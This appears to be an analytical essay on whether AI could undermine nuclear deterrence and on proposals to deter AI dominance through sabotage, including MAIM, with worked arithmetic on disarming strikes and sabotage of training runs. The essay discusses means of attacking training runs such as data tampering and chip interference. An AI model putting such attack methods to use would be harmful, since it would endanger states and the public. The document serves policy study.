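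The drones are the weakest part of this plan. According to Winter-Levy, most current drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, so covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. A navy could also confuse them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or by sending out drones that imitate one. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can interfere with foreign sensors. Fearon passes on a suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of any hostile navy.

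From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says that the Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force. He also cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. But the Soviet case suggests that a navy can stay vulnerable for years before it adapts.

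Building new submarines would be a slow remedy. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. In the meantime, navies would have to rely on quicker measures such as decoys and changes to patrol routes.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move at night or under cloud. AI is much better suited to finding these trucks in satellite images than to finding submarines. Both countries have paraded their launchers in public, so there are plenty of pictures to train a system on.

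The attacker must also strike before a launcher gets far from where it was seen. If a launcher can drive at 30 kilometres an hour and the warhead arrives 20 minutes after the sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the delay falls to 10 minutes, the area shrinks to 79 square kilometres, and the attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it. But if the launcher drives twice as fast, the area goes back to 314. (Roads and terrain would reduce all these figures.)

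Lalwani mentions several equally simple options for the defender, including nets over roads, dummy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites themselves. AI may also help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective. In Ukraine, both armies already use decoys that copy the appearance, radar reflection and heat of real equipment, so the enemy wastes ammunition on them, according to an analysis by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, West Point. Decoys would be a bigger problem for a nuclear attacker, which could not simply fire again the next day.

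### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Finding nearly all of a rival's launchers is not enough to rule out retaliation. If an attack destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all n launchers is 0.99ⁿ. The table compares the results for per-launcher probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying all, at 0.99 each | Average number surviving, at 0.99 each | Chance of destroying all, at 0.999 each |
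|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 2 | 82% |
| 400 | 2% | 4 | 67% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200 launchers, the attacker's chance of failing against each one could be no more than about one in 1,900. The defender can make this harder by building more launchers or convincing dummies, both of which use up warheads.

In a real attack, failures would probably be correlated, because a single wrong assumption about how the enemy disguises its launchers could spoil the attack on many of them at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, and the attack destroys each launcher with probability 0.81 if the flaw is present and 0.9995 if it is not. The average probability is still 0.99, and on average two of 200 launchers still survive. But the chance of destroying all 200 rises from 13 per cent to 86 per cent, and if the flaw is present, about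 38 launchers survive on average.

Correlated failure therefore makes complete success more likely than the table suggests, but makes failure much worse. When an attacker fires twice at each target, however, correlation makes complete success less likely. If the two shots were independent, and each had a 99 per cent chance of success, only one launcher in 10,000 would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be 98 per cent. But if the first warhead missed because the AI had mistaken a dummy for a launcher, the second would probably hit the same dummy.

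An attacker would not know which of these calculations applied. No government can rehearse destroying another country's nuclear forces, so an estimate like 0.99 would come from simulations built on the government's own assumptions. It would therefore be less certain than the arithmetic based on it. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together.

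### Disrupting command and control

An attacker might try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Nuclear command and control includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the leaders who decide how to respond, and the links that carry their orders. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network, while the Modern War Institute counts more than 250. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

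Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, and the hardest to assess from public information. AI systems have become much better at finding flaws in software. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, but still doubts that an attacker could hack early-warning systems outright. He expects attacks that confuse or delay these systems, or make officers trust them less. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons themselves use fairly primitive technology and are not connected to networks, so the systems that transmit launch orders are the more likely target.

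Hackers would probably have to get into an adversary's nuclear systems long before a war and stay there. If the adversary found them, it might conclude that an attack was about to begin. The same risk would keep the hackers from testing their software on the real network. Fearon recommends separating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and protecting orders with random codes printed on paper. He also observes that damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Winter-Levy therefore sees a cyberattack mainly as a way to gain time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

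Some countries have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system. According to the Modern War Institute, North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Against such a country, cutting off the leadership might trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Those states may also have the least money for reliable sensors, which would make a mistaken launch more likely.

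### Missile defence

The attacker could also try to shoot down the missiles the enemy launches in retaliation. A missile fired from Russia or China travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and reaches the United States in less than 30 minutes. In that time, defenders have to detect it, predict its path, tell its warhead from decoys and hit the warhead. AI could help predict the path more accurately and perhaps distinguish the decoys better. But it would need good data on what enemy decoys look like, and Winter-Levy notes that rivals could hide or falsify that data during their missile tests.

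Cost has been as much of an obstacle to missile defense as physics. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean missile from space would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Interceptors orbit the earth, so nearly all of them would be in the wrong place when the missile took off.

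If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this advantage. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold for a country with a large lead in AI, while a rival without good AI would still pay the old price.

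However, Pimpale's own example needs more than a tenfold cut. In it, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even the tenfold cut is uncertain. At two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and administration made up between about half and two thirds of spending, so costs would fall only two- or threefold if AI made all of that free. The rest of the cut would have to come from production, which includes materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale replies that some components are expensive mainly because of the research behind them. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

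Missile defence does not have to be perfect if an earlier strike has already destroyed most of the enemy's weapons. If the enemy has 200 launchers with one warhead each, and the strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker has a 13 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. If interceptors also stop 90 per cent of the remaining warheads, that chance rises to 82 per cent. This combination of a first strike and missile defence is the strongest part of the case that AI could undo deterrence. But a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one escaped and fired them all, interceptors that stopped 99 per cent of warheads would have only a 13 per cent chance of stopping every one.

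A defender could also deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. It is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, and describes the weapon's effect on stability as ambiguous. The missile may help Russia get past defences and so preserve deterrence. But if Russia launched it early in a crisis to protect it from attack, other countries might take the launch as preparation for war. Fearon adds that if smugglers can bring large quantities of drugs into a country, a state could probably bring in a small nuclear device.

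### Methods nobody has thought of

These countermeasures address threats that people can already describe, but those who expect more from superintelligence say it would invent others. Goldstein and Salib report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few writers on AGI to discuss the question directly, claims that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are unsure whether he is right. They think the most common mistake is to underrate what AI could do, and the second most common is to imagine an AI that can do anything.

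Fearon objects that nobody can make policy on the assumption that AGI can have any power the laws of physics permit. Each time someone names a defence, someone else can imagine an AI that defeats it. He remarks that if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, nuclear weapons might not be among that country's five worst problems. He therefore looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the general gives the order. Outcomes such as wars depend on too many small, unseen events for anyone to forecast them exactly. Even a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

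Geist goes further and argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally impossible, even with a quantum computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Even if it is proven that no computer can solve a problem in every case, a computer might still solve a particular case well enough. Fearon's limits have a similar gap, because moving a launcher randomly makes its next position unpredictable but doesn't hide it from a satellite that can already see it.

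The speed of invention matters as much as its limits. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* asks what would have happened if the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to attack. In reality, each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to respond. If a country used AI to make decades of progress in a year or two, its rival might not have time to respond.

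Winter-Levy accepts this and says the critical question is whether AI produces a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states are vulnerable until they adapt. He thinks some advances would be easier to notice than others. Rivals can see a country fill the ocean with sensors or launch thousands of interceptors, but they may not notice if it gets much better at analysing satellite images it already has. Even then, its armed forces would need time to test the breakthrough and plan around it, particularly when a mistake could destroy their own country.

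The danger also depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not undo China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to protect its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position is likely to weaken over time, according to the post. Smaller nuclear states would be the most exposed. The post also describes how the country leading in AI could weaken a rival without a first strike, by making a series of demands that are each too small to justify nuclear war. It acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which demand would lead the rival to use its nuclear weapons.

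### Certainty or confidence

No state needs to be completely certain of success to attack, but in peacetime it would need to be nearly certain. Suppose a government counts disarming a rival as a gain of 1 unit and a failed attempt as a loss of L units. If it expects peace to continue unless it attacks, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above L/(L + 1). That threshold is 98 per cent if losing several cities in a failed attempt would be 50 times as bad as disarming the rival would be good, and 83 per cent if failure would be only five times as bad.

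Strategists disagree about which of these numbers is more realistic. The most common view among academics, according to Winter-Levy, is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long favoured damage limitation, which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of 20. On this view, AI could make a first strike more attractive even if it would not destroy every weapon. The forum post suggests that willingness to accept damage also depends on the kind of government, and that an authoritarian state might attack with a smaller lead than a democracy would want.

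More accurate weapons could also make leaders less reluctant to strike first. Pimpale argues that very precise missiles could carry smaller warheads, so that a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. Concern about accuracy predates the current interest in AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two scholars warned in 2006, and again seventeen years later, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. Nobody attempted a disarming strike in that time. The United States also did not attack the Soviet Union during its brief nuclear monopoly after 1945, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to leaders' fear of another war and of being seen as the aggressor. A president would also have to trust the AI. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe it if told that a system had found all of China's weapons with complete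 certainty.

In a crisis, the required confidence is much lower. Suppose the same government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will strike first, causing a loss of 50 units. Waiting is then worth −15 on average, and attacking is the better choice if its chance of success is above 69 per cent, rather than 98. If the rival reasons the same way, each side's fear increases the other's. Fearon considers such mutual fear a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned strike in peacetime, and that seems right. AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous long before it could guarantee a successful first strike.

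Coercion requires even less, since a threat can work without being carried out. Pimpale expects a state that could disarm its rivals to have enormous leverage. But if the threatened state itself estimates an 87 per cent chance that at least one of its 200 launchers will survive, it has good reason to refuse a demand for territory, and the state making the threat knows this.

### What threatened states would do

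A government that begins to doubt its ability to retaliate is unlikely to wait for proof. It can build more weapons, keep them on higher alert, or let junior commanders launch them if headquarters stops responding. Goldstein and Salib also mention the extreme option of threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile at home, which no missile defence could stop and which could cause a nuclear winter that harms every country. Nearly all these measures protect the ability to retaliate but make accidents or unauthorised launches more likely. Winter-Levy points out that even driving mobile launchers faster raises the risk of accidents.

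Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds a similar pattern in how states are likely to use AI. The more confident a nuclear state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A state with a vulnerable force has more reason to accept that risk. His conclusion is tentative because nuclear forces have only begun to adopt AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that the nuclear powers have not agreed what the promise to keep humans in control means or how anyone would enforce it.

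Pimpale and the sceptics disagree about whether a disarming strike will ever be possible, but they largely agree about these reactions. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and shorten the time they allow for decisions as soon as they believe AI may threaten their deterrent, years before anyone finishes the satellites and interceptors. Lalwani and Winter-Levy advise governments to check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and to be careful about boasting that AI will produce a wonder weapon.

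A treaty limiting satellites and interceptors would help the weaker side, but Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign one, because it would give up an advantage for little in return. He may underrate the leader's own interest in keeping its rival's missiles off hair-trigger alert. He also thinks that a lagging state could not win by building more silos if each one cost more to build than to destroy. Such a state would have reason to target the leader's AI advantage, and to do so early, before the leader had trained the systems that its rival feared.

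## Preventive attack and the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

A state that expects a rival's AI to threaten its nuclear forces can build more missiles, or it can attack the AI project before it is finished and makes the rival stronger. Karl Mueller of RAND discusses the second option in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The possible targets he lists include data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs, assassins or threats. Mueller distinguishes these preventive attacks from pre-emptive ones, which a state launches to strike before its enemy does. Preventive war is usually illegal, though pre-emptive war may be legal.

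### What leaders believe

According to Mueller, the AI race can cause a war only if leaders come to want to use force, for instance out of fear or overconfidence, and deterrence fails, so that they judge an attack better than the alternatives. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe. A government that thinks its rival is months away from being able to disarm it with AGI might attack, even if Fearon is right that AGI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power.

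A government may also attack despite poor prospects if it thinks that doing nothing would be worse. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941 and thinks that Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI decisively might feel similarly. But he warns against assuming that they would. They might be content to follow American companies, steal or copy their results, and try to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

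If beliefs matter this much, exaggeration is dangerous. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, though he admits that a government has much less influence on those beliefs than companies trying to attract investors. Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that officials ought to know if a world-changing technology is coming, but that telling them may give them a reason to consider war.

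Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was commenting on a RAND study of how likely such a war is. In an earlier version of the study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) listed the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applied them to three scenarios involving AGI. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This agrees with Powell's condition for war. The finding is a judgement based on scenarios, since nobody has data on AGI monopolies. But it suggests that the leader may be more likely to attack, whereas the usual picture is of a desperate laggard bombing the leader's data centres.

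### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about when such fears would be most dangerous. Kreps thinks the worst time is the approach to AGI, when every government knows that something important is coming but none can tell how close the others are. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is even harder for outsiders to judge. Kreps concludes that a quick move to AGI would be safer than a slow one if governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the size of training runs. Once AGI arrived, it could help leaders forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If rivals used compatible simulations, they might misread each other less often.

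Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that companies racing towards this are already cutting corners. Outside testers get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes waited many months before releasing one. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do.

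Brundage expects governments to face the same pressure. The Cold War powers had many years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction and set up talks between their armed forces, but an AI breakthrough could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might then feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information.

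Part of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty, while Brundage's timetable leaves hardly any such period to shorten. But her argument has a weakness whatever the dates, because uncertainty is only one of the reasons states fail to reach a deal, and openness does little about the commitment problem. If two governments could both see that one of them would be dominant within a year, there would be no misunderstanding between them, and the other would have a clearer reason to attack.

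Kreps's argument also requires states to be open while they race. She accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. A fast, open race may well be safer than a slow, secret one, but a fast, secret race seems more likely than either, and her argument gives no reason to think that would be safe.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

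Some strategists would rather use the fear of preventive attack than remove it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from a bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale, one of the two contractors that Transformer describes as promoting an AI race in Washington. Even so, the three oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China could watch the construction by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed.

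Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's project to build superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. If the rival kept control, it might be able to dominate everyone else. If it lost control, every country would be in danger. Other states would therefore try to stop the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

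MAIM begins with espionage. Intelligence agencies break into a laboratory's messaging software or its employees' phones to find out what the laboratory is training. If they judge the project to be a threat, they first respond covertly. An insider tampers with the training data, or hackers make the chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs also go wrong by accident, which helps hide the attack.

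If covert sabotage is not enough, the attacker can openly disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station by cyberattack. The next steps are missile strikes on the data centres and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Iran showed that such strikes are possible when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though it was already in a conflict with the United States.

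Developers could not easily protect their data centres. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and remain exposed to hackers and disloyal employees. They conclude that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, whether or not their governments recognise it.

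They still want governments to make the arrangement safer. Each state should make clear which actions would provoke which response, and build its data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help distinguish dangerous training from ordinary commercial services. States should also agree not to fortify their AI projects. They model this last idea on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

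The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, and each stage has a nuclear counterpart.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state watches for | Signs of a nuclear attack | A project that could lead to AI dominance |
| What triggers the response | The attack | A judgement that the project is too dangerous |
| The threatened response | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage, up to strikes on data centres |
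| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| The result if deterrence works | States keep nuclear weapons but do not use them | No state completes a bid for dominance |

MAD and MAIM differ mainly in timing. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate if a rival uses a weapon it already has, while under MAIM, it threatens to stop the rival from acquiring a capability at all. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened, because it will still be able to retaliate. A state that relies on MAIM has to act on a forecast instead of waiting for proof, since a rival with a finished superintelligence might be able to block the sabotage.

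Michael Mazarr of RAND says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. The Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a standing policy. Hendrycks largely accepts this description but not the criticism. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), his reply to critics with Adam Khoja, calls the parallel with MAD a teaching aid and says that MAIM more closely resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

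### Whether rivals could see enough to act

A policy of sabotaging dangerous projects requires knowing which projects are dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the things governments can see most easily, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 that had needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors. The release surprised investors and senior officials in Washington, even though American agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years.

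A state could misjudge a rival's AI project in either direction. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for a rush to superintelligence, or it might miss an important new model design. There are also many laboratories to watch. The AI Frontiers essay counts at least a dozen working on leading models in the United States alone. A spy close enough to judge a laboratory's progress is also close enough to steal its methods, so the laboratory's government can hardly see the spying as stabilizing.

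An invented example shows how often the alarm might be false. Suppose that in any given year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence. An intelligence agency detects this in 90 per cent of the years when it is true, and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when it is not. Over 1,000 years, the agency would give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Nearly three quarters of its warnings would be wrong, even though it is quite good at its job. In 1979 American officers could establish within minutes that no Soviet missiles were coming, but nobody can check so quickly whether a training run is about to produce superintelligence.

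Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Governments would still spy on each other and panic. In their view, MAIM would at least give governments a reason to accept inspections, which they are unlikely to do without pressure.

The reply is partly fair, but a policy can worsen a danger it did not create. Once a government has announced that it will sabotage any project it considers too advanced, developers in the other country have a strong reason to hide their progress. The threat could lead to more inspection or more concealment, depending on how frightened governments behave. Hendrycks and Khoja optimistically assume that it would lead to more inspection.

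### Where to draw the line

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a threshold that everyone knows will provoke an attack. Superintelligence has no agreed definition, so its arrival would be harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify starting a war.

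Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AI systems were designing the next generation with no people involved. David Abecassis, a critic they discuss, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. They reply that most projections are of months to years, and that with inspections, states could agree on earlier limits if necessary.

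Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No one knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the American power grid. Laws that rely on vague words such as "reasonable" also restrain people. But the two concede that "AGI" would have too little meaning to work as a red line.

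The comparison with the power grid is of limited help. A state that shuts down another country's electricity knows the act is hostile, even if it is unsure how the victim will respond. A company that automates its own research a little more each month may not think it is doing anything hostile, and can truthfully say that people still choose its goals. A vague threat works well against a plainly aggressive act but badly against the last stage of a gradual and profitable change, because the company has no obvious place to stop.

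### Hitting the targets without starting a nuclear war

In an earlier essay, Mazarr, Mueller and Iskander Rehman argued that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple.

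Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this directly, but they describe a smaller task. The most advanced training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. An attacker might therefore need to disable only the one or two largest training projects, which is more plausible than bombing hundreds of sites. Such an attack would stop working once a developer could spread its training over many places. Engineers would also keep what they had learned even if their equipment were stolen or damaged, so sabotage would more likely delay a rival than defeat it.

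An attacker would also have to consider how a nuclear-armed victim might respond. Mueller thinks that nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces do much to discourage large attacks on either country's territory. He is equally sure that a sufficiently subtle or limited attack carries little or no risk of a nuclear response, though nobody knows in advance where that threshold lies.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. In their view, MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because a state would act whenever it thought its survival was at stake. They argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Few people see it that way today, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd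 in 1930.

This explains why a state might want to attack, but not why the victim would not retaliate. The difficulty for MAIM's advocates is that the attacks states would dare to carry out are mostly ones a determined rival could survive. The threat to corrupt a training run is credible because such sabotage is deniable and kills nobody, but it may delay the rival by only a few months. Missiles could do lasting damage, but a government that fired them at another nuclear power's territory would be risking its own cities.

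### What the target stands to lose

Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a state gains little by giving in to the threat of sabotage. It loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope to keep the project.

Invented numbers can show how the chance of punishment needed to deter a project depends on the severity of the punishment. Suppose that a successful bid for superintelligence would be worth 100 units to a state and that the attempt uses resources worth 10. If sabotage destroys the project and does no other harm, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. If the attackers also do 50 units of damage to the rest of the country, the limit falls to 60 per cent. If the punishment were a nuclear war that did 10,000 units of damage, a chance of about 0.9 per cent would be enough to deter. Nuclear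 threats can therefore work even when they are quite doubtful, whereas a threat to sabotage a project has to be nearly certain, and it is much less certain than that because projects are hard to observe and the threat is hard to make credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Rivals could begin with mild interference to show how strongly they objected, and might steer the state away from the riskiest methods. If it kept fortifying its data centres and refusing to talk, they would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using MAIM to slow a race. But Mazarr notes that any state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack altogether. The threat therefore also gives developers a reason to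 hurry.

### China's nuclear programme, 1961–1964

The United States faced a simpler version of this decision in the early 1960s when, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The conditions for a preventive attack were unusually favourable. China had no nuclear weapons to respond with, the United States had thousands, and the Chinese programme depended on a few large plants. President Kennedy was alarmed enough to have an envoy raise the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1963, but Khrushchev showed little interest. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather allow a Chinese test than attack without provocation. China exploded its first bomb the following month.

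So a government can seriously consider a preventive attack for years and still decide against it, even when its rival has no nuclear weapons. The case also supports Mueller's point about beliefs. Kennedy had feared that a Chinese bomb would transform the balance in Asia, but China built a fairly small arsenal, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. An attack in 1964 would have started a war over a danger that turned out to be smaller than Kennedy had expected.

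A government considering an attack on an AI project today would have more reasons to hesitate than Johnson had in 1964, because the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons and their AI projects are harder to assess than a uranium plant. But it might also feel more pressure to attack. Johnson could tolerate a Chinese bomb because the American arsenal remained far larger, whereas a leader who believed that a rival's superintelligence would make every other weapon useless could not rely on an existing arsenal. American restraint in 1964 is therefore better evidence of how governments would respond to a rival's ordinary AI advantage than to the extreme one that MAIM is meant to prevent.

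### Making attacks pointless

A state can also discourage preventive attacks by making them unlikely to achieve much. Mueller lists this among several approaches, including threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival, and warns that these approaches can interfere with one another. For example, a government cannot make its data centres as hard as possible to destroy while also leaving them exposed as a sign of good faith.

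In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) emphasize resilience. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand sabotage, and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A government confident that it would survive coming second would have much less reason to attack whoever was ahead.

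Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and prepare its power grids and other services to keep working through an attack.

These proposals contradict MAIM on whether AI projects should be hard to destroy. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr think they should be, while Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy fortification as a drastic escalation. Both sides appeal to the Cold War. Submarines made the Cold War more stable because they protected each side's ability to retaliate, which threatened only an attacker. A fortified data centre instead protects a project that might one day give its owner an overwhelming advantage. If that advantage is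 likely to come slowly and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, rivals will have time to adjust and can tolerate the fortifications. If it could come within a year, they might see the start of construction as their last chance to attack.

Resilience would also have to be built in advance, and measures such as duplicate data centres and tighter security cost money and slow down research. In the United States, private companies make most of these decisions. Mueller expects firms to resist these measures unless someone convinces them that the danger is real, which is hard to do without the alarming talk about AGI that he advises governments to avoid.

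## How AI could disturb the international order without a war

A strike on a rival's data centre is an act of war, so the danger of preventive attack fits the claim that AI's distinct geopolitical risks arise mainly where war is possible. Harms that need no fighting fit it less well. A government can cut a country off from AI, a small group can release a disease, AI systems can break into other people's computers without orders, and people can lose control of the systems they have built. In their collection on the AGI race, Kreps and colleagues use "stability" mainly to mean the absence of conflict between states, but they add that AGI could upset economies and institutions without leading to such conflict.

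Supporters of the claim can reply that these harms trouble relations between states only because the states fear war. One way to check this is to imagine each harm occurring between two friendly states, such as France and Germany. If the harm would still be serious, something other than fear of war must explain why.

### Dependence on foreign AI

When a country buys something essential from abroad, the seller's government can threaten to cut off the supply. The threat works best when the buyer would lose a lot, could not soon find another supplier, and knows that the seller would lose little. AI could make such threats stronger. A mill that had bought a foreign steam engine could keep using it after an embargo, but a company that rents AI from a foreign data centre loses access as soon as the owner closes its account. Chips fall between the two, because they keep working after the sale but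 soon need replacing with better ones. Running a finished model also takes chips, and newer models can use more computing power by reasoning for longer before they answer. Pruet and colleagues ask whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power.

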